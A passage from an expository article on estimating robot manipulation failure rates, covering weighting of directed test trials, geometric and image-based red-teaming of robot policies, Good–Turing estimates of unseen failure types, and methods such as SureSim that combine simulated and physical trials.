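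Each pull has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, because pulls are 25 times as common in the test as in use. Each of the other trials has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The weighted estimate is

(10 × 0.04 + 1 × 1.96) / 100 = 2.36%

Most of this figure comes from a single failure. If that trial had gone well, the estimate would have been 0.4%. Combining separate Clopper–Pearson limits for each group gives a 95% upper bound of about 11% on the failure rate in use, which happens to equal the raw rate.

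This test measures the overall failure rate less precisely than 100 trials drawn from ordinary use. Its standard error is about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the random trials, because the tester used half the trials on a disturbance that causes only a sixth of the failures. Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate is least noisy when *q*(*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*)√*f*(*x*), the frequency in use times the square root of the failure probability. That rule would assign only about six of the 100 trials to the pull.

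Directed trials help much more when nearly all failures come from a few rare conditions. If the true failure rate without a pull were one in 10,000, the same 50–50 split would be as precise as about 1,300 random trials. But the tester couldn't tell from the test itself that the rate was this low, because 50 trials without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to 5.8%.

### If the 2% is a guess

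A lab that hasn't counted the pulls in a real kitchen has to guess their share. The next table shows how the estimate changes with that guess when the robot fails in 10 of 50 pulls.

| Assumed share of pulls in use | Estimate with one failure in the other 50 trials | Estimate with none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2.1% | 0.08% |
| 2% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 4.0% |

In the middle column, a guess that is wrong by a factor of five matters less than the noise from so few trials. In the last column, the estimate is directly proportional to the guess. This is usual for a rare, dangerous failure that only one disturbance can cause. In that case, a few hours spent counting how often people pull the cup away could improve the estimate more than another hundred trials would.

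Publishing the failure rate for each disturbance seems better than publishing only the weighted total, because a user whose kitchen is busier than the lab assumed can then apply different weights.

### Why an improvising tester leaves no weights

Every weight depends on *q*(*x*), the probability that the test would include disturbance *x*. A tester who improvises, for example by sliding the cup left on a hunch, can't say whether that probability was 30% or 90%.

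Some disturbances may have zero probability during testing. For example, a tester who stands on one side of the table might never pull the cup towards the other side. If people do this once the robot is in use and it fails, no weighting of the recorded trials can account for those failures.

Sorting the trials into groups afterwards helps only partly. The tester could calculate the failure rate for all slides to the left and multiply it by the share of such slides in use. But a tester trying to beat the robot makes fast, late slides, while someone clearing a table may move the cup slowly. The group's failure rate then describes the tester's slides rather than the ones in use.

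A tester can still use judgement if the final choice is random. Before each trial, the tester writes down a probability for every disturbance on a list, such as 70% for the left slide that looks promising and 30% spread over the rest. A computer then picks one using those probabilities. If left slides make up 2% of use, a failure under one has a weight of 0.02/0.7, or about 0.03. The tester can change the probabilities after every trial, because each weight uses the probability that applied at the time. The estimate is still correct on average as long as every disturbance that occurs in use has some chance of being picked and the number of trials is fixed in advance.

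Those chances shouldn't be too small. If conditions that make up 90% of use get only 5% of the trials, each failure among them counts as 18, so the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

### Misshapen plugs and bottles on real robots

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for small changes in an object's shape that would make a robot fail. They chose the shapes in a simulator and checked a few of them in physical trials.

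The search starts with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a screwdriver. A person or a vision-language model picks a few points on its surface to move and others to hold still, and software bends the surface smoothly between them. The simulator then runs the unchanged policy on many bent versions, each in a range of starting positions. The software keeps the shapes that caused the most failures, alters some of their points and repeats the tests.

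For grasping, Goel and colleagues searched for bent versions of 22 household objects. The shapes they found reduced the simulated success rate by an average of 76% relative to the original objects. Random changes to randomly chosen points reduced it by 63%, so much of the effect didn't require a clever search. When they limited the average distance the points could move, the reduction was 58%.

They then 3D-printed four of the failing shapes. Two were plugs for an insertion task, which an xArm 6 attempted 40 times per shape. The others were a mustard bottle and a screwdriver, which a Franka arm tried to grasp 20 times each.

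| Object | Success with ordinary shape | Success with failing shape |
|---|---|---|
| Plug, first shape | 90% | 22.5% |
| Plug, second shape | 90% | 55% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% |

All four drops are too large to plausibly be due to chance. The simulator had predicted success rates of 25% and 45% for the two plugs, close to the measured 22.5% and 55%, although with 40 trials per plug, the measured rates are uncertain by roughly 15 percentage points either way.

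Goel and colleagues' next experiment showed that the printed bent plugs could fit the socket, so the earlier failures were due to the policy. After more training in simulation on each bent plug, the policy inserted the first in 90% of physical trials and the second in 82.5%.

The trials confirm that these four shapes cause failures on real robots. They are weaker evidence about the search in general. Even if the four had been a random sample of everything the search found, four failures out of four would show, with 95% confidence, only that at least 47% of those shapes cause failures on real robots. The trials also didn't include randomly bent objects, so they can't show how much the search improved on random choice. Nobody knows how often a robot will encounter a plug bent in this way, so the results don't give a failure rate in use.

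The search needs little operator time, but *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (Goel, 2026) reports that it takes hours per object. The thesis adds a model, trained on the shapes from earlier searches, that proposes new shapes in seconds. In simulation, the model produced a failing version of more than 80% of objects that were not in its training data. Like Uesato and colleagues' predictor, it relies on past failures to find new ones.

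A search designed to improve a policy may discard scenes that a safety tester wants to find. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) run a policy four times in each simulated scene and give the scene no credit if all four attempts fail. They retrain the policy on its own successes, so they need at least one per scene. A scene in which the policy fails 90% of the time would get no credit about two times in three. Someone choosing scenes for a physical safety test should drop that rule, after checking that the task is still possible.

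### Predicting failures from edited photographs

A simulator that looks realistic enough for a camera-based policy can take months to build. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) edits photographs of the real scene instead.

An image editor changed one thing in images from the start of ordinary trials, for example by turning the table blue or adding a person beside it. The editor made four versions of each image, and a vision-language model chose the best one or rejected them all. This gave 100 edited images for each of 12 changes.

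The next step measures how unusual an edited image is for the policy. The policy converts each image into a long list of numbers, which it uses to compute the robot's movements. The software calculates the distance between the edited image's list and the lists for the most similar ordinary images, and flags the edited image if the distance is above a threshold.

Majumdar and colleagues' two grasping policies each failed in about 35% of ordinary trials, so they chose the threshold that flagged about 35% of ordinary images. The predicted failure rate for a change to the scene is the share of images edited with that change that score above the threshold. If 80 of the 100 images with a blue table were flagged, the predicted failure rate would be 80%.

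More than 500 physical trials tested the predictions, with at least 20 for each policy under each change. At 67 seconds per trial, these would take more than nine hours. The rank correlation between predicted and measured success rates was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The method correctly predicted that raising or lowering the table would reduce success more than having a person stand close to it. In the physical trials, the change in height cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

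The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Majumdar and colleagues describe these errors as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. With 20 trials per change, even perfect predictions would appear to be off by up to about nine points on average, so the description is fair for the first policy but generous for the second, whose error is about twice that limit.

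The ranking is more useful than the individual rates. Testing one policy under all 12 changes, with 20 trials each, would take about four and a half hours. Testing only the three changes predicted to be most harmful would take 67 minutes. A few trials under the changes predicted to be harmless would still be worthwhile, because a correlation of 0.8 still allows a prediction to be badly wrong.

The method is poorly suited to tests in which people disturb the robot, because it uses only the first image of each trial, taken before anyone has moved the cup or touched the arm. It also can't detect changes that don't show in an image, such as a heavier cup. Majumdar and colleagues suggest analysing images from later in the trial, which might reveal a displaced cup, but they haven't tested this. For now, a lab could use the method to choose the lighting or table, but would have to choose the disturbances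 another way.

### Failure types that nobody has seen yet

Testing may miss some kinds of failure, however the tester chooses the trials. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next trial will show a new kind. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

The estimated chance that the next trial will show a new type of failure is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. Suppose a tester runs 40 trials and sees five types of failure, once each: a missed grasp, a dropped cup, a collision with the shelf, a frozen arm and a grasp of the tester's sleeve. The estimated chance that trial 41 will show a sixth type is 5/40, or 12.5%.

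This works because each of the 40 trials can be treated as if it came after the other 39. A success, or a failure of a type seen at least twice, has a match among the other trials, but a failure of a type seen only once does not. Five of the 40 trials had no match, so if the trials are independent draws from the same mix, the next one should have about a 5 in 40 chance of producing a failure type not yet seen.

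With so few trials, the estimate is very uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 23%, and even that is rough because only five failure types have appeared exactly once. If no type has appeared exactly once, the formula gives zero, which is too optimistic. For example, after 40 trials with no failures, the chance of a failure in the next trial could still be as high as 7.2%, and any such failure would be of a new type.

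The result also depends on how the tester defines a type. If the missed grasp, the dropped cup and the grasped sleeve all counted as "gripper errors", and the collision and the frozen arm as "arm errors", the tester would have seen one type three times and the other twice. No type would have appeared exactly once, and the estimate would have fallen from 12.5% to zero without any change in the robot. The tester should write down the categories before the first trial, and make them narrow enough that two failures in the same category would need the same repair.

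Like a failure rate, the estimate applies only to the mix of disturbances used in the test. A tester who switches to a new kind of disturbance after each discovery will probably see new types of failure more often than the formula predicts.

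## Adding simulated trials to a few physical ones

Simulated trials cost little, but their success rate may differ from the physical robot's. According to *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, the two main causes are that simulated robots respond differently to commands and that simulated camera images look different from real ones. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) present SureSim, a method that uses a few physical trials to measure and correct the simulator's error. In tests on a robot arm, it reduced the number of physical trials needed by 20% to 25%, but it gave no reduction when the robot hardly ever failed.

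### Correcting the simulated average

The tester draws a large set of test conditions at random, such as different cups in different places, and recreates all of them in the simulator. The physical robot attempts only a random few. Each of these matched conditions has both a physical and a simulated score, and the average difference between the two is an estimate of the simulator's error. SureSim adds this difference to the simulated average:

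estimate = average simulated score + average of (physical score − simulated score) on the matched trials

Suppose the robot recovers the cup in 80% of 10,000 simulated trials. In the 50 matched conditions, the simulated robot recovers it in 70% and the physical robot in 60%. The correction is −10 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 80% to 70%. The physical trials alone would have given 60%, but those 50 conditions were probably harder than average, because the simulated robot also did worse in them than in the full set of trials.

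Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Astronomers, for example, can use it to classify galaxies by combining a few human labels with a computer's guesses for many more images. The estimate is correct on average no matter how bad the simulator is, as long as the matched and extra conditions come from the same distribution.

### The value of a matched trial

Let *Y* be the physical score for a condition, *F* its simulated score, *n* the number of matched trials and *N* the number of extra simulated ones. If the simulated average comes only from the extra trials, the variance of the estimate is

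Var(*F*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *F*)/*n*

More simulation reduces only the first term. The second depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. The correction removes a constant error, such as always scoring ten points too high, but errors that vary from trial to trial make the estimate noisier, even if they average to zero.

The tester can multiply the simulated scores by a constant, so that a less reliable simulator counts for less. With the best constant and unlimited simulation, the variance falls to Var(*Y*)(1 − *ρ*²)/*n*, where *ρ* is the correlation between physical and simulated scores. Physical trials alone give Var(*Y*)/*n*, so *n* matched trials are worth

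*n* / (1 − *ρ*²)

ordinary physical trials. A correlation of 0.8 makes each trial worth 1/0.36, or about 2.8 trials, while a correlation of 0.3 makes it worth only 1/0.91, or about 1.1.

SureSim doesn't scale the simulated scores. If these vary as much as the physical scores and have correlation *ρ* with them, *n* matched trials give an estimate as precise as *n*/(2(1 − *ρ*)) physical trials alone would. When *ρ* is below 0.5, the estimate is less precise than one from the *n* physical trials alone.

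| Correlation | Value of 20 matched trials, best scaling | Value of 20 matched trials, no scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22 trials | 14 trials |
| 0.5 | 27 trials | 20 trials |
| 0.8 | 56 trials | 50 trials |
| 0.95 | 205 trials | 200 trials |

### SureSim's tests on a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a Franka arm. One had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it with other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose policy that they had fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object in a box.

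They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They also copied the table, cameras and background into the simulator. The extra simulated trials used objects from an existing library, up to 700 for the tomato policy and about 2,100 for π0. They gave partial credit, such as 0.5 for grasping an object without moving it to its destination.

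Each test used 60 physical scores, each matched with a simulated score. For the tomato policy, each physical score was the average of five attempts with one object, so the 60 scores took 300 rollouts. For π0, each physical score came from one attempt, with the object at a randomly chosen position. The simulated scores averaged 20 simulated attempts, from slightly different positions, for every physical attempt.

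The fourth column of the table is calculated from the published variances, assuming unlimited simulation and no scaling.

| Test | Correlation | Average physical score | Calculated value of 60 matched scores | Reported saving in physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 116 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 92 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 29 | None |

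For the tomato policy, SureSim reduced the average width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Reaching that width with physical tests alone would have taken about 80 objects, so SureSim would have saved roughly 100 rollouts, or just under two hours at 67 seconds each. The team estimated these savings after the fact, by repeatedly drawing 60 objects at random from the 120 it had already tested.

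Building the simulated scene and objects probably took longer than two hours. A lab can reuse a simulator for later policies, but each new policy needs new matched trials because the simulator's error may differ from one policy to another.

For π0, most of the simulator's predictive value seems to have come from one difficult position. The published averages imply that the physical robot scored about 0.98 at the three easier positions and 0.35 at the fourth. When the team left out the difficult position, the correlation disappeared.

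A lab could use this pattern without a simulator by running exactly 15 of the 60 trials from each position instead of choosing positions at random. Based on the published figures, this would probably have reduced the variance by about 54%, compared with 35% for SureSim's correction with unlimited simulation.

### Why the savings were smaller than the formula predicts

The variance formula gives the 60 tomato-policy scores an effective sample size of about 116, but the interval widths imply only about 80. Limiting the extra simulation to 700 objects lowers the calculated size to 108, which explains a little of the gap. Most of the rest comes from how SureSim constructs its interval.

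SureSim avoids the normal approximation by using Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting method, which tests every possible average score and keeps those that the results don't rule out. The resulting interval has the stated confidence with any number of trials, but it is usually wider than one based on the normal approximation.

The correction adds to this problem. A physical score is between 0 and 1, but the difference between a physical and a simulated score can be anywhere from −1 to 1. SureSim's main version also multiplies each measured difference by (*n* + *N*)/*n*, which is about 13 for 60 matched and 700 extra conditions, so the betting method has to allow for very large values. Another version, which calculates separate intervals for the simulated average and the correction and then adds them, needed far more simulation to reach the same precision.

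*Sim2Val* (2025) presents a related method that weights the simulator according to the correlation in the matched trials. Badithela and colleagues tested it using one simulator setting in place of the real world, so they could estimate the true average from many trials. As they added simulated trials, the method's confidence intervals missed that average more often than they should have. The method can give the simulator too much weight when the matched set is small. In the team's tests with artificial data, SureSim's intervals kept their stated confidence level.

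SureSim's guarantee still requires the matched objects and the extra library objects to come from the same distribution. In the four-position test, π0's average simulated score was 0.82 on the matched objects and 0.77 on the library objects. That gap lowers the corrected estimate to about 0.78, from 0.825 for the physical trials alone. If the library objects are harder, the estimate applies to a different mix of objects from the one tested physically. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say solving it would take large shared collections of objects and 3D models.

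### Simulating a tester's slide

Nobody disturbed the robot in these tests. To use SureSim with a sliding cup, a lab would have to simulate the slide as well as the starting scene.

Simulating the planned slide in both the matched and the extra simulations would be better than filming each physical slide and replaying it in the simulator. Differences between the plan and what the tester does would then lower the correlation without biasing the estimate. With replayed slides, the matched simulations would include the tester's late and clumsy slides while the extra ones would follow the planned list, and this mismatch could bias the estimate. If the tester improvises, there is no list from which to draw the extra simulated slides.

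A slide that starts as the gripper closes also depends on friction between the fingers, the cup and the table. Badithela and colleagues list contact and friction among the things that simulators model inaccurately. Goel and colleagues' simulator came within about ten percentage points of the measured success rates for two misshapen plugs, but SureSim saves physical trials only if the simulator also predicts which trials are likely to fail.

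Even a perfect simulator is of limited use when the outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose half of the slides are easy and half are hard, and the robot recovers from 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. If a simulator predicted these probabilities exactly, its predictions would have a correlation of only 0.44 with the physical outcomes, and 20 matched trials would give about as precise an estimate as 25 physical trials alone. Averaging several physical attempts for each slide would raise the correlation, but would use up the trials that SureSim is supposed to save.

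### When the matched trials contain no failures

Suppose the robot recovers in all 20 matched trials, both physically and in simulation, and fails in 1% of 10,000 extra simulated trials. The measured correction is zero, so the estimated failure rate is 1%.

In the 20 trials, the physical robot never failed when the simulator predicted success, but the 95% upper bound on how often this happens is still 13.9%, the same as the bound on the failure rate from physical trials alone. Adding the 1% simulated failure rate raises the bound on the physical failure rate to 14.9%, so the simulation has not tightened the bound.

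The π0 test with three easier positions had a similar problem. The robot's physical scores were nearly all perfect, and the difference between physical and simulated scores varied about twice as much as the physical scores did. SureSim's interval was still valid, but no narrower than one from physical trials alone.

Badithela and colleagues say that labs should check whether the difference between simulated and physical scores varies less than the physical scores do before running large-scale simulations. This check is unreliable with only one or two failures. A tester could learn more about the simulator from slides that make the robot fail about half the time, although the simulator's error on those slides may not apply to gentler ones. The team suggests concentrating physical trials where simulation and reality differ most, but leaves this for future work.

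### Later methods without matched trials

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the matched simulation with a learned model that predicts physical scores. The model can learn from simulated trials, earlier policies and other robots, and a separate set of physical trials corrects its predictions. In tests on driving and robot manipulation, this reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%, so ten physical trials used for the estimate gave as much precision as up to 16 would without the method. Rare failures are still a problem because the correction depends on a small number of physical outcomes.

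Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, analysed a test in which a swinging pendulum hit a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. They could not apply SureSim because the recorded test had no matching simulated trials. In their own method, they use predictions from many simulators to choose how to bet on the next physical result, but count only physical results as evidence. Bad simulators can therefore widen the interval without making it invalid.

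Across several tests with up to 30 trials, Chen and Weng's intervals were on average 32% narrower than those from other methods. Some of those methods were weak, so the improvement over the best one was probably smaller.

Neither SureSim nor the betting method directly tests whether one policy is better than another. Snyder and colleagues note that existing methods for combining physical and simulated trials don't address such comparisons. A lab could apply SureSim's correction to the difference between two policies' scores, but each matched condition would then need two physical and two simulated trials.

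Chen, Mahboob and Weng, in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, argue that correction methods can't fully use cheap simulation because physical trials remain scarce. Betting has the same limitation when no physical trial fails. In a bet against a failure rate of *p*, each success can multiply the evidence by at most 1/(1 − *p*). After 20 successes, the evidence can reach the required value of 20 only for failure rates of 13.9% or more, however good the simulators are.
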